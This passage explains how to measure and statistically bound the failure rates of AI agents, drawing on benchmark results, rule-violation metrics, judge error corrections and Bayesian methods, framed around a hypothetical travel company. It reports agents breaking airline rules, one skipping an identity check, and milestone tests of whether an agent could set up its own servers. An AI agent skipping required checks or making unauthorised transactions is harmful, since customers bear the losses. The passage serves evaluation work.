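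The other approach uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which each has a probability that depends on the variables leading into it. The variables might include attackers' skill, the model's abilities and the strength of defences. The result is the probability that a threat crosses a preset threshold, which could trigger an audit or a pause in deployment. Standard networks can't represent feedback, such as defenders adapting to an attack. They also grow quickly. A yes-or-no variable that depends on ten others needs 1,024 probabilities.

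The scenario approach seems better suited to finding the step where a safeguard would help most, while the network seems better suited to deciding whether a risk has crossed a threshold. Workshop participants increasingly agreed that the field would need several models, partly because these questions differ. They disagreed about how finely to divide the path to harm, and many doubted that extra detail was worthwhile when the data were so poor. Some objected to using language models in place of scarce human experts, while others wanted to find out whether it works. Jackson and colleagues warn that asking AI systems to estimate the risks of AI systems could be circular. Participants did not agree on how often to update a risk model, though most wanted new evidence, not just a fixed schedule, to trigger updates.

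The participants also did not settle how to validate a model of catastrophes that have not happened. Two known weaknesses of current risk models make this more serious. Most of them treat their inputs as independent, although an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. If each of two steps in an attack has a 10% chance of success, both succeed 1% of the time when they are independent and 10% of the time when they always succeed or fail together. The risk models also cover only some of the ways that harm could happen, so participants thought that many may in effect give lower bounds on risk. A lower bound can show that a system is too dangerous, but showing that it is safe enough requires an upper bound.

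### Who has the standing to set the rate

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that a public authority set the acceptable probability of failure and the conditions in which it applies. Engineers would then test whether a system meets that limit. This separates the value judgement of how much harm is acceptable from the technical question of how much harm the system does. Levy and Perl object that no major framework for regulating AI specifies an acceptable probability of failure.

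Developers mostly choose for themselves how much risk to tolerate. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lets them decide what risk is acceptable but requires them to define measurable criteria in advance, so that they can't adjust the criteria just before a release. *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, published in AI Frontiers, argues that future rules should set explicit thresholds, although this is still hard to do for every risk. Developers of the most capable models usually rely on capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). These thresholds don't specify how much harm is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 4% for setting a risk tolerance,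 partly because its framework called for "acceptable" risk without defining it.

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked 166 experts in 2024 to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement that AI companies alone should set thresholds averaged −1.43, the lowest score of all 98 statements. Letting governments alone set them averaged −0.42. The experts strongly agreed that conflicts of interest can influence the process (1.54). They were less sure whether thresholds should be quantitative, with 32% neither agreeing nor disagreeing.

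The travel company has a conflict of interest too, because it saves money on staff while its customers bear the losses. It knows its own business well enough to propose ten events a year. But customers or a regulator should be able to reject that figure, and everyone should settle on a number before the test results come in.

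## Choosing metrics for an agent's runs

Most agent benchmarks report the share of tasks that an agent completes, which is a poor measure of its safety. In test results published online by Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 79.5% of its runs on airline tasks from τ-bench and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash completed 80.8%, a difference of one run in 78. But GPT-5.5 broke at least one of the airline's rules in 6.4% of runs, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, and the average severity was 0.6 on a scale where 0.25 is low and 1 is high. Gemini 3.5 Flash broke a rule in about 3% of runs, with an average severity of 0.25, according to Princeton's *Provider* page for Google. GPT-5.5 broke rules in five runs and Gemini in two, which is too few to rank the models, but the completion rates gave no sign of any difference in rule-breaking.

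One reason is that a benchmark may check only that the agent did what it was supposed to do, not what else it did. *T1-Bench* (2026) passes a run if the agent made every required tool call, with the right parameters and outputs. It measures this by recall, which falls when a call is missing but not when there is an extra one, so an agent could change a customer's flight as she asked, also cancel her hotel, and still pass. *τ-bench* would detect the cancellation because it compares the whole database with the correct final state, but it doesn't check the steps the agent took. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that skips the identity check because the caller has volunteered a booking reference. The booking ends up correct because the caller happens to be the right person, but someone who guessed a reference could get past the agent in the same way.

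Completion rates can also penalise caution. If a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete and hands the task to a person, a benchmark that requires a finished booking would count this as a failure, though Pan and colleagues would count it as a success.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers who run each task several times use two measures with confusingly similar names. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k independent runs succeeds. *pass^k* (pronounced "pass hat k"), which τ-bench introduced, is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent solves a particular task 80% of the time, then

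pass@k = 1 − 0.2^k

pass^k = 0.8^k

| Runs (k) | At least one succeeds (pass@k) | All succeed (pass^k) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 51.2% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 32.8% |
| 8 | 99.9997% | 16.8% |

pass@k makes sense for writing code, where a developer can test eight attempts automatically and keep one that works. The travel company can't cancel a flight eight times and keep the best cancellation. It needs to know how likely eight customers with the same request are to all get the right result, which is pass^8.

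If c of n test runs succeed, the standard estimate of pass^k is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k runs from all n. With eight successes in ten runs, the estimate of pass^3 is 56/120, or 46.7%. Cubing the observed 80% success rate gives 51.2%. Cubing overestimates pass^3 on average, because a lucky sample raises the cube by more than an equally unlucky one lowers it.

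Benchmarks average these figures over many tasks, and the average success rate doesn't determine pass^k. An agent that always solves 80 tasks in 100 and never solves the other 20 has a pass^k of 80% however large k is. In 2024, GPT-4o solved about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on a single try and had a pass^8 of about 25%. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, its pass^8 would have been 2%, so it must have been solving some tasks almost every time. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) also found that real runs systematically depart from the simple formula. The paper calls GPT-4o's 25% "pass@8", which must be a slip, because extra attempts can't lower the chance of at least one success.

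*SEATauBench* (2026), which tests agents in Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by the single-try success rate to separate consistency from ability. The result is 0.64 for an agent with an 80% chance of solving each task and 1 for an agent that always solves the same 80 of 100 tasks.

Both measures also apply to harm. If a run without a harmful event counts as a success, an agent at the travel company's tolerated rate of 1 in 100,000 has a pass^10 of 99.99%. Its chance of getting through the year's million tasks without a harmful event is about 0.005%. For a fraudster who can keep trying, the relevant formula is pass@k, with a successful fraud counted as the success. A trick that works on 1% of attempts has about a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 independent attempts.

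### Twelve metrics in four groups

Rabanser and colleagues wanted metrics that would not simply rise with the completion rate. They looked at how engineers assess aircraft, reactors, cars and industrial plant, and found four recurring concerns. They turned these into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

| Group | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
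| | Action mix | Whether the runs use the same kinds of action |
| | Action order | Whether they take those actions in the same order |
| | Resources | Whether cost, time and number of calls stay stable |
| Robustness | Faults | How much of its usual success rate the agent keeps when tools fail |
| | Environment | How much it keeps when field names or data formats change |
| | Prompt | How much it keeps when the request has different wording |
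| Predictability | Calibration | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate |
| | Discrimination | Whether it is more confident about the tasks that it gets right |
| | Brier score | Both of these together: 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of runs in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they occur |

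For outcome consistency, a task with an observed success rate of p scores

(2p − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. With five runs of a task, five successes score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1. This is deliberate: a company can keep an agent away from refunds that it always gets wrong, but it can't plan around an agent that approves the same refund three times out of five.

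An early version of the paper used a formula that overestimated the variation between runs. The formula gave 0 to any task with both successes and failures, so succeeding in four of five runs scored no better than succeeding half the time. The final paper corrects the formula, but Princeton's *Methodology* page still gives the old one.

Even the corrected score tends to be too high when there are few runs. A task with a true success rate of 50% should score 0, but with five runs it scores 0.2 on average. The formula is also of little use for rare harms. If the travel company applied it to unauthorised transactions, an agent with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would score 0.9996, and an agent ten times safer would score 0.99996.

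Consistent actions make an agent easier to audit, but they are not always desirable. An agent that knows several routes to a solution may cope better when one is blocked, so Rabanser and colleagues suggest that users drop the metrics for consistent actions when they value flexibility.

The predictability metrics matter if the company wants the agent to act alone when it is confident and to pass other tasks to staff. This requires good discrimination, which is the probability that the agent reported higher confidence in a randomly chosen success than in a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. An agent that reports 80% confidence every time and succeeds 80% of the time has perfect calibration, but its discrimination is 0.5, so its confidence doesn't help staff decide which tasks to check. On τ-bench, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.52 for discrimination and GPT-5.5 scored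 0.72. The agents reported their confidence after each run had ended. By then an irreversible cancellation has already gone through, so the company would need to ask before the agent calls the tool and test whether those answers discriminate any better.

### What the tests of 15 models found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing, calculation and reading files, and 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, leaving out the 24 that contained errors. The paper describes five runs of each task, although the published τ-bench percentages are consistent with three. The researchers had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each request, with typos and abbreviations such as "pls". In other tests, they renamed data fields, changed date formats, and injected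 faults such as timeouts into tool calls with a probability of 0.2.

The fault test was milder than this figure suggests. In the paper's pseudocode, the test software itself retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery, before the agent receives an error. The share of calls that end in an error is therefore

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1%

This may help explain why 12 of the 15 agents kept about 95% or more of their usual success rate. Rewording the request lowered success rates more. On GAIA, one agent kept only 66% of its usual success rate, while another kept all of it.

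The overall reliability score averages the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability, using the Brier score for predictability. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while completion rates climbed steadily. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which averages the two benchmarks, completion ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87.

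However, these two ranges are hard to compare. An agent that nearly always fails scores high on consistency, and its robustness is measured relative to its own low success rate, so even a very weak agent's reliability score is well above zero. The best agent's gap to a perfect score is 76% smaller than the worst agent's on completion and 58% smaller on reliability. By this measure, reliability still lags, but by less than in the raw ranges.

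Progress was also uneven. Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, released 13 months apart, completion on GAIA rose from 46.7% to 79.2% and reliability from 0.74 to 0.84. But GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists its reliability as 0.89 on τ-bench but 0.79 on GAIA, so a company can't assume that a score from one kind of work will carry over to another. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task.

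Violations fell much more clearly. Average compliance across both benchmarks ranged from 0.67 to 0.99, and the most recent models generally did best. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page, no agent scored below 0.98 for compliance on GAIA, so the agent that averaged 0.67 must have broken a rule in about two-thirds of its airline runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke a rule in 14% of airline runs, compared with about 3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

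A higher completion rate did not guarantee fewer violations. GPT-5.2 completed 60.3% of its airline runs and broke a rule in 5.1%, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. GPT-5.5's completion rate was 19 percentage points higher, and it broke a rule in 6.4% of runs, a difference of one run.

The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds, the kinds of transaction the travel company handles. Even the best agent's rate of about 3% would mean more than 25,000 violations in a million tasks. That number isn't comparable with the company's limit of ten unauthorised irreversible transactions a year, because the rules cover far more than those. But an agent with a compliance score of 0.97 can still break rules every day.

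### Multiplying frequency by severity

The combined safety score is 1 minus the risk per task, with rule violations as the harmful events:

compliance = 1 − (runs with a violation ÷ all runs)

harm severity score = 1 − average severity of the runs with a violation

safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm severity score)

If a run contains several violations, only the worst one counts towards severity. An agent with no violations gets a harm severity score of 1.

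Suppose agent A breaks a rule in 4% of tasks, always with low severity (0.25), and agent B does so in 1% of tasks, always with high severity (1.0). Their safety scores are the same:

agent A: 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99

agent B: 1 − 0.01 × 1.0 = 0.99

Over a million tasks, A commits 40,000 minor violations and B commits 10,000 serious ones. They tie only because one serious violation scores the same as four minor ones. If a minor violation costs the customer $10 and a serious one costs $2,000, A does $400,000 of damage and B does $20 million. Scores also can't exceed 1, so cancelling one family's holiday and cancelling all of a tour operator's bookings could count the same.

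Ties like this occur in the real results. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both score 0.97 for safety on τ-bench. GPT-5.2 had slightly fewer violations, but their average severity was higher, at 0.625 against Gemini's 0.5. The difference in frequency is again a single run.

GPT-5.5's results illustrate why Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall reliability score. The model's reliability on τ-bench is 0.89. Adding its safety score of 0.96 as a fourth, equally weighted component would raise the overall score to 0.90, even though the model broke a rule in about one run in 16. Rabanser and colleagues propose treating safety as a hard constraint, so that an improvement elsewhere can't offset any decline in safety.

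Within the safety score, a drop in minor violations can still offset a rise in serious ones, so the travel company would do better to publish the number of violations at each level of severity, along with the number of runs. Customers and regulators could then apply their own weights or compare each level separately.

### The limits of the scheme

GPT-4o judged whether each run broke a rule and how badly, and Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that using a model as a judge brings its own reliability problems. Their method of converting its scores also makes violations look milder. The judge scored severity from 0 to 10, under instructions that described 6 to 8 as "high" and gave exposure of personal data as an example. The conversion then treated scores above 5.5 and up to 8 as medium, with a weight of 0.5. If the judge scored a leak of a customer's passport number as 7, the leak would therefore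 count as half as bad as the worst violations.

The rules given to the judge may not match a company's own rules. One rule flagged a cancellation only if the customer had neither requested nor confirmed it. A judge could decide that "just sort it out" was a request, but the travel company's definition requires the customer to agree to the specific transaction. The company would have to write its own rule and score the runs again.

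The two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and the researchers tested each with a single scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. They also removed deliberate randomness where they could, which may make agents look more consistent than they would be with the settings that give the best completion rates. The study did not cover deliberate attacks. Results may also differ on longer tasks. Khanal and colleagues tested ten open models on tasks that would take a person from a few minutes to more than two hours. The models' average score for partial completion fell from 0.90 on the shortest software tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 for document processing.

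As long as agents fail some tasks, two agents with the same completion rate can differ in ways that matter. One may always fail on the same tasks, which its developer can find and fix, while the other fails on different tasks each time. Some critics might say that better models will make all these metrics redundant, because an agent that completes every task is automatically consistent and can truthfully report complete confidence every time. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect agent but reply that current agents are far from perfect, and that researchers keep making benchmarks harder as models improve.

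The results give the critics some support, since the agent with the lowest completion rate also had the worst compliance, and the agent with the highest completion rate had the best compliance. But their argument holds for safety only if the benchmark counts every violation as a failure. Under τ-bench's scoring, an agent could complete 100% of its tasks while skipping the identity check in all of them.

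## Bounding the failure rate from test runs

Suppose an agent causes a harmful event in a fraction p of its runs, and no run affects any other. The chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance exactly 5%. With α standing for the 5%,

(1 − p)^n = α

p = 1 − α^(1/n)

When p is small, (1 − p)^n is almost equal to e^(−np), so the bound is about −ln(α)/n. At 95% confidence (α = 0.05) this is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. At 99% confidence it is about 4.6/n.

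| Clean runs | 95% upper bound | Harmful events in a million tasks at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |

The rule of three is slightly cautious. It requires 3,000 clean cases to bound a failure rate at 1 in 1,000, whereas *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) finds that 2,995 are enough when it applies the exact formula to false accusations by a detector of AI-written text. Many evaluations of agents and models use about that many runs or fewer. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that 2,000 runs per model typically show no failure, but that this does not establish the failure rate. For the travel company, 2,000 clean runs would still be consistent with up to 1,500 unauthorised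 transactions a year.

Some software reports a two-sided 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end and raises the upper bound from 3/n to 3.7/n. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses this two-sided version. A company that only needs an upper bound on its agent's failure rate should use the one-sided bound and say that it is one-sided.

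An agent can meet its target failure rate and still fail the test. If the travel agent's true failure rate were 1 in 200,000, half the tolerated rate, it would complete 300,000 runs without a failure only about 22% of the time. To have a 90% chance of no failures, it would need a true rate of about 1 in 2.8 million. So a company that plans on zero failures is assuming that its agent is far safer than it wants to claim.

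### When some runs fail

The Clopper–Pearson method extends the calculation to tests with failures. If k of n runs fail, the upper bound is the failure rate at which a result of k failures or fewer would happen only 5% of the time. It is the value of p that solves

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i runs fail. With k = 0, only one term remains, and it gives the formula for clean runs.

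Suppose two of the travel company's 10,000 runs contain an unauthorised transaction. If the true rate were 5 in 10,000, the chance of two or fewer failures would be about 12%, so that rate is still plausible. At 6.3 in 10,000, the chance falls to 5% (0.2% for zero failures, 1.2% for one and 3.6% for two). The one-sided 95% upper bound is therefore 6.3 in 10,000, or 630 events a year, compared with 200 at the observed frequency. The two-sided 95% interval is about 24 to 720 events a year.

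A company can also plan a longer test that allows a few failures. This table gives the number of runs needed to support a failure rate bound of 1 in 100,000 at 95% confidence, and the chance that an agent with half that failure rate would pass.

| Failures allowed | Runs needed | Chance that the safer agent passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 474,000 | 31% |
| 2 | 630,000 | 39% |
| 3 | 775,000 | 46% |

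The company has to pick a row before it starts testing.

### Many runs of few tasks

The Clopper–Pearson guarantee requires independent runs from the same distribution. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing control policies, meets this requirement by drawing a new starting state and new random disturbances for every run. Agent benchmarks usually repeat a fixed list of tasks instead.

Rabanser and colleagues run 26 airline tasks from τ-bench five times each, for a total of 130 runs. If all 130 were clean and independent, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 2.3%. But an agent might always fail on one customer request in ten and handle every other request safely. A random sample of 26 requests would include none of the failing ones 6.5% of the time, and repeating each request five times wouldn't change that. If each run instead had an independent 10% chance of failure, 130 clean runs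 would happen about once in a million tries. To get a bound that also holds for an agent that always fails on certain requests, the tester has to set n to the number of tasks, 26, which gives 10.9%.

Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes, but a clean record can't show where, because testers need failures to see whether they cluster. When failures do occur, researchers can resample whole tasks. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of agents that work in a user's files and applications, has 328 cases derived from 76 source tasks. Its uncertainty intervals come from 5,000 artificial samples, each made by drawing 76 tasks with replacement and including every run of each. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) likewise treats its 2,705 runs as repeated observations of a much smaller set of tasks. Resampling doesn't work for a clean record, because every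 artificial sample is also clean and the interval runs from zero to zero.

Different tasks can also be too similar to count as independent. If the travel company had a model write 10,000 requests from 50 templates, the cautious value of n would be 50, and the bound would be 5.8%. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong et al., 2026) lists estimating bounds from dependent runs as an open problem. The company can mostly avoid this problem by running 300,000 different requests once each, which it could take from nearly four months of its own traffic. Repeated runs are still useful for measuring consistency, but they are a poor way to bound rare harm.

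### Attempts that build on one another

Independence can fail in use as well as in testing. To find out whether an agent could complete a dangerous task, such as setting up its own servers, developers may divide the task into milestones and start the agent from a prepared state at each one. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, worked out what it means for a persistent agent if every such test fails. Suppose there are k milestones, the agent passes each with a small probability p per attempt, and it gets B attempts in all. Its chance of finishing is then roughly

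B × p^k if every failure sends it back to the start

(B × p)^k / k! if it keeps the milestones it has passed

With four milestones, a probability of 1 in 1,000 and 100 attempts, the first formula gives 1 in 10 billion and the second gives about 4 in a million, roughly 40,000 times higher.

The same test record can therefore support very different claims, depending on whether progress survives a failed attempt. Suppose the agent fails all ten tests at each of four milestones, and its developer wants to claim, with 97.5% confidence, that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing. The record supports this claim for up to 169 attempts if failures erase all progress, but for only ten if progress survives. Both figures assume that success is never more likely in real use than it was from the prepared states, whatever has happened earlier, and the tests don't check this assumption. If a fraudster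 gets a booking reference from the travel agent in one conversation and uses it in the next, he has kept his progress, so the company can't treat his attempts as independent draws from the agent's failure rate.

### Stopping early and reusing the tests

Suppose the travel company wants to show that its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. It checks the results after 3,000 runs and stops if there are no failures. Otherwise it continues to about 4,740 runs and stops if there has been only one, then to 6,290 for two and 7,750 for three. Whenever it stops under these rules, the Clopper–Pearson bound is just below 1 in 1,000, and someone who saw only the final result would find no error in the arithmetic. But an agent whose true failure rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 would pass at one of these four checks about 11% of the time, more than double the 5% that the confidence level allows. More checks would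 raise this further. Throwing away a failed batch and starting again is worse. With ten batches of 3,000 runs, the same agent has a 40% chance of at least one batch with no failures.

The simplest remedy is to fix the number of runs and the pass mark in advance. Otherwise the company can use a *confidence sequence*, a series of bounds designed to hold at every look simultaneously. Such methods needn't be much looser. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) compared several bounds on simulated samples of 200 with a true error rate of 10%. The average upper bound was 14.3% for Clopper–Pearson and 15.6% for a method from the same family as confidence sequences. Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any score between 0 and 1, gave 18.7%. (Hoeffding's inequality is far worse for rare failures. After 3,000 clean runs it gives a bound of 2.2%, where the exact method gives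 0.1%.)

Fixing the agent and rerunning the same tests can make the bound even more misleading. Suppose there are 1,000 traps, each of which occurs in one request in 100,000 and always makes the agent fail, so its failure rate is 1%. A test on 10,000 requests would reveal about 95 of the traps. The engineers fix all 95, rerun the same 10,000 requests and find no failures. They might claim a failure rate below 3 in 10,000, but about 905 traps remain, and the true rate is about 90 in 10,000.

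That calculation assumes perfect fixes. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a fix may introduce a new fault and that the damage from a bad fix has no upper limit. Even successful fixes bring diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In one command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

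New test requests after every fix would solve the problem, but they cost money. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reuse the same requests. It studies systems that repeatedly modify themselves and keep the changes that score better on a fixed benchmark. A change can score better by luck, because it was the best of several candidates or because there were many rounds of testing, or because the system has adapted to the benchmark's particular questions. The paper's method, REUSE, returns only the decision to accept or reject a change, never the scores or the failed tasks. Later changes can then depend on the test set only through the list of past decisions, and REUSE divides the permitted error among all the lists that could arise. In 200-round experiments on a classification task, up to 20.7% of the changes accepted by rival methods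 were not real improvements, compared with 0% for REUSE.

The travel company could apply the same idea to a failure rate. Suppose it allows itself ten versions of the agent, tests each on the same hidden requests, tells its engineers only "pass" or "fail", and stops at the first pass. Dividing the 5% error equally among ten versions leaves 0.5% for each, and the bound for a clean run becomes 5.3/n. To support a bound of 1 in 100,000, the company would need about 530,000 hidden requests instead of 300,000. That is far fewer than ten new sets would require, but the engineers have to find the cause of each failure from other tests.

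### When the judge makes mistakes

All these bounds assume that the judge recognises every harmful event and raises no false alarms. Suppose instead that the true failure rate is 0.1%, and that the judge is a language model that catches 90% of harmful events and wrongly flags 0.5% of clean runs. In 10,000 runs this would happen on average:

| | Harmful runs | Clean runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
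| All runs | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |
| Flagged by the judge | 9 | 50 | 59 |

About 85% of the flags are false alarms, and the share of flagged runs is nearly six times the true failure rate. A judge that is right about 99.5% of clean runs can still be wrong about most of the runs it flags, because clean runs are much more common than failed ones.

Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this in 1978, for medical screening. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes it for failure rates:

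corrected rate = (f − b) / (c − b)

Here f is the share of runs that the judge flags, b is the judge's false-alarm rate and c is its catch rate. In the example, (0.0059 − 0.005) / (0.9 − 0.005) recovers the true rate of 0.1%. If the judge flags harmful runs only slightly more often than clean ones, c − b is close to zero, and dividing by it magnifies any error in f or b. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction then becomes unstable.

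The company has to estimate b and c from runs that people have also labelled, which adds uncertainty of its own. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include it in the interval. Leaving out their small-sample adjustments, the standard error of the corrected rate r is

√[ f(1 − f)/n + (1 − r)² × b(1 − b)/m₀ + r² × c(1 − c)/m₁ ] / (c − b)

where people have labelled m₀ clean runs and m₁ harmful ones. Suppose the judge flagged 90 of 100 harmful runs and 10 of 2,000 clean runs in this labelled set. The corrected rate is still 0.1%, but adding 1.645 standard errors puts the 95% upper bound at about 0.42%. A perfect judge that found ten failures in 10,000 runs would have given 0.17%. About four-fifths of the variance comes from doubt about the false-alarm rate, so the company should label more clean runs before it labels more harmful ones.

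Judge errors and repeated tasks can both widen the same interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of review comments were similar. In each of 10,000 simulated repetitions, it resampled whole papers and redrew the judge's accuracy. A tester of agents could do the same, resampling whole tasks instead of papers.

The correction is not feasible at the travel company's target of 1 in 100,000. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a failure rate is below a limit by converting the limit into a share of flagged runs. With this judge, a perfect agent would have 0.5% of its runs flagged, and an agent exactly at the limit would have 0.5009% flagged. People would have to label about 170 million clean runs to measure the false-alarm rate precisely enough to tell these two agents apart. The method is far more practical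 at the 25% failure-rate limit used in the paper's main illustration.

A better approach for rare harms is to have people check every flag. In 300,000 runs, the judge would raise about 1,500 false alarms, which a small team could review, leaving only the failures it misses to account for. The judge caught 90 of the 100 failures in the labelled set. If its true catch rate were known to be 90%, the bound after n runs with no confirmed failure would be 3/(0.9n). Because the rate is only an estimate, we allow a 2.5% chance of error for it and another 2.5% for the test itself. The catch rate is then at least 82%, and the bound is 3.7/(0.82n), or about 4.5/n. The company would therefore need about 450,000 runs with no confirmed failure.

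This assumes that the 100 harmful runs in the labelled set resemble the agent's real failures. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an ordering agent for a Singapore coffee brand whose automatic check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, although people who read them confirmed 23 defects. The check depended on crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules, and did not use the output of the language model that scored the conversations. In a later set of 220 conversations, that model noted 114 suspected faults in the order confirmation or the cart, and filed 113 of them under "brand voice" because its form had no category for them. None of the 114 caused the check to fail.

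If a check catches none of the relevant failures, its clean results are compatible with any failure rate, so no statistical method can use them to bound that rate. The travel company cares about unauthorised orders, so it should plant some in its test runs and confirm that they set off an alarm.

### What earlier evidence can add

Bayesian methods can use what the travel company knows about its agent beyond the test results, such as how its engineers built the confirmation step. They start from a *prior*, which describes how plausible each failure rate seemed before testing, and then give more weight to the rates that make the test results most likely. If every rate from 0 to 1 seemed equally plausible before testing, then after 10,000 runs without a failure there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 3 in 10,000. This matches the 95% upper bound, but the conclusion depends on accepting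 the prior.

Using this kind of prior, Littlewood and Strigini showed that after any period without a failure, the chance of another failure-free period of the same length is only 50%. If the travel company's tests resemble real use, its 10,000 clean runs give it a 50% chance of serving the next 10,000 customers without harming any of them. It serves that many in less than four days, and its chance of going a whole year without harming a customer is about 1%.

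A more favourable prior needs its own evidence. The company might cite the fact that its last five agents were safe. If each project succeeds independently with the same unknown probability, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 6 in 7 chance, or 86%, that the sixth agent will be safe too. Even this may be too high, because Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing way to measure whether new software is similar enough to the old.

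Experts can rarely say how plausible every possible failure rate is, but they may be able to state a single belief, such as "I am 80% sure that the rate is no higher than 1 in a million." *Conservative Bayesian inference* starts from such a statement and makes the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with it. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) laid some of the groundwork by studying what can safely be concluded from an expert's uncertain claim.

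Let θ be the expert's confidence that the failure rate is at most ε, and let L be the higher limit that the company wants to support. The worst case consistent with the expert's belief is that the rate is exactly ε with probability θ and just above L otherwise. After n clean runs, the probability that the rate is within the limit is therefore at least

θ(1 − ε)^n / [ θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − L)^n ]

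For a limit of 1 in 100,000 and an expert who has some confidence in 1 in a million, reaching 95% takes this many clean runs:

| Expert's confidence before testing | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 327,000 |
| 80% | 173,000 |
| 90% | 83,000 |
| 95% | 0 |

Good prior evidence can reduce the testing needed by more than two-thirds. But the last row shows a danger, because an expert who is confident enough at the outset makes testing unnecessary. And if the company stopped after 3,000 clean runs, the 80% would rise only to 80.4%, so nearly all of its final confidence would come from the expert.

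Small tests are much better at ruling out very high failure rates than at confirming very low ones. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000 and can say nothing about the other 1%. In the worst case, the agent fails every time if the expert is wrong, so the chance of failure on the next task is about 1%, a thousand times the rate the expert believes in. Completing 10,000 runs without a failure rules out an agent that bad, and the worst-case chance of failure on the next task drops to just over 1 in 100,000. The tests alone could not have shown such a low rate, but they protect the company against the agent being far worse than its expert believes.

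### How far testing can go

The classic argument against relying on testing alone to prove very low failure rates came from aviation. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy under test would take over a million years, on average, to fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average. By Littlewood and Strigini's 50% rule, a billion failure-free hours would give only an even chance of a billion more.

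Kalra and Paddock applied the same arithmetic to self-driving cars in RAND's *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. To show at 95% confidence that its cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of continuous driving. In 2019, Zhao, Robu and colleagues replied that the calculation ignores everything known about a car before it goes on the road. They used conservative Bayesian inference to include that knowledge, which reduces the required mileage only if the earlier evidence is good.

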